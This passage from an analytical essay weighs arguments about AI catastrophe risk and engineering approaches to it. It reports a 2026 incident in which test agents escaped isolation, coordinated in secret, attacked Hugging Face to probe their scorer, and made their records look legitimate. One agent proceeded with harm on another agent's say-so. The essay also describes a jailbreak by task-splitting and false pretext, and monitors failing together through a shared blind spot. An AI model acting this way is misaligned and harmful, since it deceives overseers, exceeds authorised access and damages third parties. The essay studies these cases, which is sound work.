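| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate subjective and highly unstable. In May 2022 he added that it had risen to more than 10%.

Halving any one of the six numbers halves the result, to about 2.6%. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about everything else but thought safe systems were only half as likely to be much harder to build would get that figure. Doubling the same number, from 40% to 80%, gives about 10%. Raising each of the first five numbers by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives less than 2%, so two people could roughly agree about every premise and still differ sixfold about the danger.

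Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and forgetting this can make the result misleadingly low. The fifth, for example, is the probability that machines will permanently disempower humanity if they have already caused a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Someone who instead estimates how likely disempowerment looks today may choose too low a number. The result can also be too high, because listing the premises doesn't ensure that the author has thought of every way the danger could be avoided.

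### How much still depends on intelligence

Carlsmith's numbers show how much this argument differs from the naive one, which treats danger as a consequence of building the machine. In his calculation, the naive argument would set every probability after the first to 100%, making the risk of catastrophe 65%. If we instead assume that people will certainly be able to build the machine and keep his other numbers, the risk is about 8%. Intelligence also affects some of the later probabilities, such as the chance that people lose power permanently, but does not determine any of them.

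Grace makes the same point by replacing the machines in the argument with corporations. Corporations can do things that no individual could, seek power, and pursue goals that often differ from what is good for people. They cause serious problems, but they have not destroyed the world. Anyone who thinks machines would be different has to include the reason in the argument.

A corporation is made of people. If its directors decided to poison a city, they would need help from chemists, drivers and accountants, many of whom would refuse or call the police. A company that ran on copies of a single program might not have anyone who could refuse. This difference belongs in the premises about means and correction, and it would remain even if the program were no more intelligent than the staff it replaced.

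Critics of the naive argument are right that it fails, because greater intelligence alone doesn't give a machine a harmful target or the means to reach it. But their objections don't answer the restated argument. Rao's objection to pseudo-traits doesn't apply because none of the premises mentions experience or relies on an undefined mental word, and Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation doesn't apply because the restated argument needs only machines that predict and steer well. To reject it, a critic has to show that one of the premises is false or too unlikely to matter, for example that training reliably produces the intended target even in situations unlike those in training.

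## Danger located in technologies and their uses

Hardly any critic of the naive argument thinks AI is harmless, so critics who also reject the restated argument still have to explain where the dangers lie. They usually point to a technology and the people who build, sell and use it. Rao focuses on the machinery, Chapman on the power it makes available, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how quickly people adopt it. Several other writers focus on how AI companies talk about their products.

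### Machinery, power, adoption and talk

Rao takes many hazards of AI seriously, including drones that kill more efficiently than guns, software that misreads X-rays, an update that disables whole fleets of Teslas, and trading algorithms that lose billions. He calls these normal engineering risks, meaning that people can manage them with the methods they already use for other machines, such as testing designs, setting standards, adding back-up parts and studying failures. He grants that the problems are hard but denies that they are of a new kind. In all his examples, a machine either does its job badly or is used to do harm. None involves a machine that works around the people trying to correct it, the case that worries his opponents most.

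Chapman, who objected to the chimpanzee comparison, argues that the danger lies in new, large, unchecked pools of power, whoever or whatever uses them. A million badly secured computers would be such a pool. A criminal gang or an AI could take them over, and securing them would protect people from both. The economics writer Noah Smith makes a similar point about disease in his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026). He fears that AI will make it possible to design viruses that kill most people on Earth. He thinks it may be secondary whether a cult, a lone nihilist or a rogue program releases them, because some people already have the will to do it.

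Chapman's version is less reassuring than Rao's because Chapman doesn't claim that anyone has the pools of power under control. Someone who believes the restated argument could even accept Chapman's version, since a machine that resisted correction would need a pool of power to draw on. The disagreement would then be about whether a machine is likely to become one of the users of those pools.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that the outcome depends on the pace of adoption and on human control over deployment. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate four stages of progress that people often merge: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The pace of the later stages depends on how quickly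 people and institutions change. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories first.

This delay gives people time to decide what to let a system do. A hospital doesn't have to connect a new model to its drug pumps on the day the model is released. If it connects one later, it can cap the doses, record every decision and leave a nurse in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls can work even on very capable systems. A bank can likewise limit a clerk's withdrawals, however clever the clerk is.

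Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow. *AI anxiety*, a February 2026 piece in the newsletter Faster, Please!, put the share of American business establishments using AI at less than one in five. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August, reported that the share had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, expect full integration to take years if not decades, but also to leave society unrecognisable. However, these figures describe adoption across firms and reveal little about the most reckless user, who could be enough to create some hazards alone.

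Farrell takes a related position in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* and questions the habit of debating whether large models are intelligent agents. On this view, a model resembles a library or a market, which lets people use what many others know. The comparison suits a chatbot that summarises what people have written. It suits an agent less well, because an agent can take actions, such as sending emails, that a library can't.

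Other critics object to how people talk about superintelligence. James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine Noema in December 2025 that such talk serves the people who make AI, and the computer scientist Cal Newport warned in 2026 that it can be misleading. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) makes both complaints, accusing the industry of cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and adding that these men now seem to believe it.

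The complaint is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. It is also hard to infer the companies' interests from their requests for regulation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) recounts that Donald Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. It answers with the economist George Stigler's finding that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A request for regulation could come from a frightened company or from one that wants to keep out competitors.

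### Rao in 2026

Rao's more recent writing still scorns AI fear but has a different target. *Cognitive Mercantilism* (Rao, 2026), an essay of 25 October, compares AI panic with the economic thinking of Europe before capitalism. Mercantilists believed that wealth was a fixed stock of land and precious metal, so one country could gain only if another lost. They also thought ordinary people were fit for little except farm work. Rao says people now think about intelligence the same way. Countries and companies hoard clever people like bullion, educated elites distrust everyone else's judgement, and commentators worry that automation will leave billions of minds with nothing to do.

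Rao answers with the history of farming. Machines took over most agricultural work, and the people who left the fields found other things to do and had more to eat. Rao has little skill at growing plants, but he eats better than an early modern peasant did. He expects that most people will likewise be able to consume a great deal of intelligence without having to produce it.

The Financial Times columnist John Thornhill called the theory seductive but open to challenge, in a column that the Uruguayan weekly Búsqueda published as *El avance imparable del capitalismo cognitivo* (2026). He wrote that, on the more conventional reading, AI is concentrating wealth and power in the hands of corporate oligarchs. This is close to Chapman's worry, and the farming analogy doesn't remove it, because grain can be plentiful even when one family owns all the mills.

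The analogy also addresses only some fears about AI. It applies to the fear that people will become useless, and perhaps to the snobbery of people who want to keep powerful tools for themselves. It is much less relevant to the fear of an agent that works around its operators, because tractors do not do that. Someone could agree with Rao that intelligence is not a fixed stock and still want a reliable off switch.

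In September, after Amodei called on companies to pace the development of the most advanced models, Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An engineer can want a slower schedule for the same reason that a builder waits for concrete to set. But Rao remained critical of the people who fear AI most. Four days later he published *EA Safety*, on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which many of them take part. He wrote "Now we have two problems" in the subtitle, in response to the movement's promise to solve AI safety.

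### Four questions for a bridge and an agent

Calling a hazard normal suggests that methods that worked on earlier hazards will also work on it. Those methods rely on certain facts about bridges and reactors, so whether they work on AI depends on how far the same facts hold for it.

| Hazard | Are failures local? | Can people learn from them? | Does it adapt to countermeasures? | Can it copy itself? |
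|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reactor | Usually, but a severe accident crosses borders | Yes, at great cost | No | No |
| Trading algorithm | Not always, since losses can spread in seconds | Yes | A little, and more when its owners adjust it | No, though rivals may build similar ones |
| AI agent | It depends on what the agent can reach | Yes, if somebody notices and survives the failure | Yes, within the limits of its ability | Only with access to its own parameters and enough computers |

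In November 1940, wind twisted the deck of the new Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State until it fell into the water. Other bridges stayed up, and engineers began testing models of new designs in wind tunnels. The wind did not adapt to the new designs. A nuclear reactor can do harm much further away, as in 1986, when the explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Even so, engineers worked out what had happened and modified other reactors of the same type.

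Trading algorithms are a harder case because they react to one another. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, before most people could have understood what was happening. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses in trading individual shares. The pauses work because an algorithm can't trade on an exchange that has stopped accepting orders. Its owners may look for ways to profit under the new rules, but they risk a fine if they break them.

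An agent differs most from a bridge in how it responds to countermeasures. By definition, an agent adjusts when obstacles appear, and a countermeasure can be one. If a company blocks one route to a file, an agent that needs the file may try another. Engineers cannot simply remove this behaviour, because customers buy agents to deal with obstacles. Developers have to train an agent to get round some obstacles, such as a broken link, and to stop at others, such as a locked account.

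None of the four answers is new in itself. Bacteria copy themselves and adapt to antibiotics, and doctors manage many of them well. Burglars adapt to locks. Computer security specialists plan for intelligent opponents, so Rao could count their work as ordinary engineering and keep his conclusion. But he would then have to drop the comparison with bridges, and the comparison with burglars is less comforting because nobody has eliminated burglary.

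In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, Grace (2026) thinks two things make AI importantly different from earlier technologies. One is that AI turns mental work, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains, into something industry can supply in bulk. The other is the arrival of what she calls "new guys". The table helps separate these claims. A glut of mental work could be dangerous even if every machine obeyed its owner, and Chapman's account of pools of power describes that danger well. If the machines also act as participants with aims of their own, a method that assumes the hazard will stay the same while people study it will not be enough.

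### When nobody gets a second try

One reply to Rao is that the first failure of a powerful AI might be so widespread that it would leave nobody able to learn from it and improve the next design. This is a fair objection to the bridge comparison, but Rao counts even nuclear weapons as a normal risk, so he does not think a hazard needs a new kind of remedy just because its worst outcome is unrecoverable.

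Engineers can learn about catastrophic failures without letting them happen, by testing parts separately and studying near misses. In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from detonating. People could use what they learned to make other bombs safer before one destroyed a city. The example supports Rao's claim that engineering extends to such hazards, but it offers little reassurance, because it was luck that the accident was only a near miss.

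Adaptive systems cause a different problem, because they can make tests uninformative. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. The cars passed, but the results were almost useless for judging their emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but Cotra argues that training could produce similar behaviour in an agent without anyone intending it.

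Adding more safeguards may help less than it seems to. Suppose a monitoring program misses one harmful action in 100. Three monitors that fail independently would all miss the same action only once in a million times, because 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 is 0.000001. Monitors built from the same model may share a blind spot, however. Reliability engineers use a simple formula for parts that sometimes fail together:

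$$P = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^3$$

P is the probability that all three monitors miss the action, *p* is the probability that a given monitor misses it, and β (beta) is the share of failures with a common cause. If β is only 0.1, so that one failure in ten comes from a shared blind spot, all three monitors miss the action about once in 1,000 times, which is a thousand times as often as independent monitors would. If the agent can look for the blind spot, even this estimate is too low, because the formula assumes that harmful actions aren't concentrated where the monitors are weak.

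Nuclear engineers developed this kind of calculation for their own plants, so it belongs to normal engineering. It shows that normal engineering takes much more work when the hazard can look for weaknesses. Rao's answer about adaptive systems depends on his estimate that a machine with a distinct alignment problem is about as likely as ghosts. His position on unrecoverable failure holds without that estimate.

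### Spies with a tireless assistant

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers told the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm with a test, and they split the operation into pieces that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

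In this case the user explains the harm, because there would have been no campaign without the spies, who gave the model its target. Rao and Chapman would both expect a case like this, but Chapman's description fits it better because the tool gave an existing group more power to do what it already did. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns. The true gain was probably smaller, since the model sometimes presented public information as secret or reported passwords that didn't work, and somebody had to check its claims.

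The way the attackers divided the work also supports a point that Narayanan and Kapoor had made some months earlier. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. They concluded that much of the defence against misuse has to be on the potential victims' side, for example in the filters that scan incoming mail. Anthropic could also watch the accounts and close them because it ran the service. It could not have done that if the spies had been running a model on their own computers.

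The case shows that an agent can carry out much of a long operation against people who would have resisted it, which makes the restated argument's premise about means somewhat easier to believe. It does not support the idea that intelligence makes a machine hostile.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 that tested a fear about misuse. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resembled part of a virologist's work. One group could use language models, while the other relied on the internet. Four of the 77 people in the group with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%).

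Only four people finished, fewer than we would expect if a language model could turn a beginner into a competent biologist. The result fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the gap between a model's knowledge and its effect in the world. A novice can read perfect instructions and still contaminate a dish. The user's manual skill was the bottleneck, much as human reviewers were in software.

The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the models' effect on the success rate runs from a drop of almost nine percentage points to a rise of six, which would nearly double the rate. People with access to the models also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though this could be due to chance. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more.

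The trial tests the part of the explanation that concerns the user. Nobody came to harm in it, and no system pursued a goal of its own. At least in 2025, access to a capable model did not by itself give an untrained person a dangerous power. The result is much less informative about a trained virologist, who is not limited by a lack of laboratory skill.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's report of 26 August, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected the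 intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own agents were responsible.

Early accounts, including Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the program that scored them worked. In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, a 31 August post in the AI-assisted section of his newsletter, Rao stresses that the agents wrongly believed this program would check how they had reached each answer and reject any reached by a shortcut. The program made no such elaborate check, but many of the agents worked on making their records look legitimate because they expected one.

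Unlike Anthropic's case, which the spies explain, this attack can't be explained by a malicious user, because no user asked for it. Deployment can explain much of it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomy helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products sound powerful. Klonick similarly warns that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to describing the agents as a civilisation, because it distracts from the failures of people at OpenAI.

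Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) gives the opposing view. Its author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the breach the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. He thinks few people are ready to acknowledge what this implies.

Both accounts can be true. Better isolation would have prevented the breach, but so would agents that stopped when they met a barrier, and OpenAI had built agents that persisted. Khlaaf's explanation is more useful for deciding who was at fault. To predict what will happen in the next test, we also need to know what the agents tend to do when someone makes a mistake in isolating them.

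In his post, Rao separates three questions that the two sides tend to merge. He finds no proof that the agents invented an ultimate goal of their own. He says they clearly made their own plans and, to some extent, organised themselves by assigning work, setting up rules and passing discoveries on to later agents. Rao rejects the grander stories about the agents, but he describes behaviour that a bridge or a trading algorithm does not show.

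The absence of a new ultimate goal is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the restated argument requires only that systems pursue a target across obstacles in ways their developers did not intend. Here, the target of passing a test was enough. One agent identified attacking Hugging Face as unauthorised harm, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission. Relying on each agent to refuse is a weak safeguard if other agents can persuade it to proceed.

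Such details call for some caution because METR could not read all the records in time and gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR warned that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Shared blind spots of this kind weaken a set of monitors. METR also warned that its choice of anecdotes may make the agents look more impressive or better coordinated than they were.

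Rao proposes an experiment that would help settle the matter. OpenAI could fix all its security mistakes, then give many agents separate, difficult tasks and a safe place to leave each other messages. If they organised themselves again, he writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm". He would also vary the conditions, for example by telling some agents that the others are rivals. This is a much better test than arguing over whether "civilisation" is the right word, and its results could count against either side.

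Slow adoption gave no protection here, because one of the models had not yet reached any customer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people control deployment still applies, but the first deployment takes place inside the company that builds the model. According to The New Indian Express's summary of his essay, Amodei fears that a slightly more capable swarm with the same faults could seize control of much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The breach does not establish that forecast, since the agents reached one company and some other systems, and people stopped them. By the four questions, the failure was fairly local and investigators learned a lot from it, but the agents adapted and rebuilt their coordination after a reset of the systems they were using.

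### Precautions that do not wait for agreement

After the breach, a follower of Rao would treat the agents' surroundings as an engineering problem. Rao calls strong isolation, close monitoring and scepticism about agents' accounts of themselves sensible precautions whichever theory of the incident is right, but adds that their success would not prove the theory behind them. Chapman's view leads to work on the pools of power, above all the insecure computer networks that any attacker could exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or preparing society to absorb failures, and distrust policies that try to keep powerful models in few hands because this creates a single point of failure. Critics of the industry's language want regulators to ask who built the system, who approved the test and who pays for the damage.

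People who think AI is a special danger ask for most of these things and some others. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, and he wants companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support developing tools for pacing automated AI research. They recommend starting with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

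Nearly everyone recommends limited permissions, separate test systems, independent monitoring and honest reporting of failures. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, draws the lesson about reporting from the breach, as bridge engineers did from the collapse at Tacoma Narrows. An engineer who thinks superintelligence is nonsense and one who expects it within five years could run the next evaluation together and agree on almost every setting.

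The two engineers would disagree about what to do if the evaluation went well. Rao's engineer would treat a good record under varied conditions as a reason to relax the controls gradually, as an airline does with a new aircraft. The other engineer would say the record's value depends on whether the agents could tell they were being tested, and on whether the next model would behave the same way. They would also disagree about models whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI connects the breach with tighter control over such parameters. Rao replies that the same incident could support the opposite policy, because defenders may need capable models of their own when a commercial model's safeguards interfere with their investigation.
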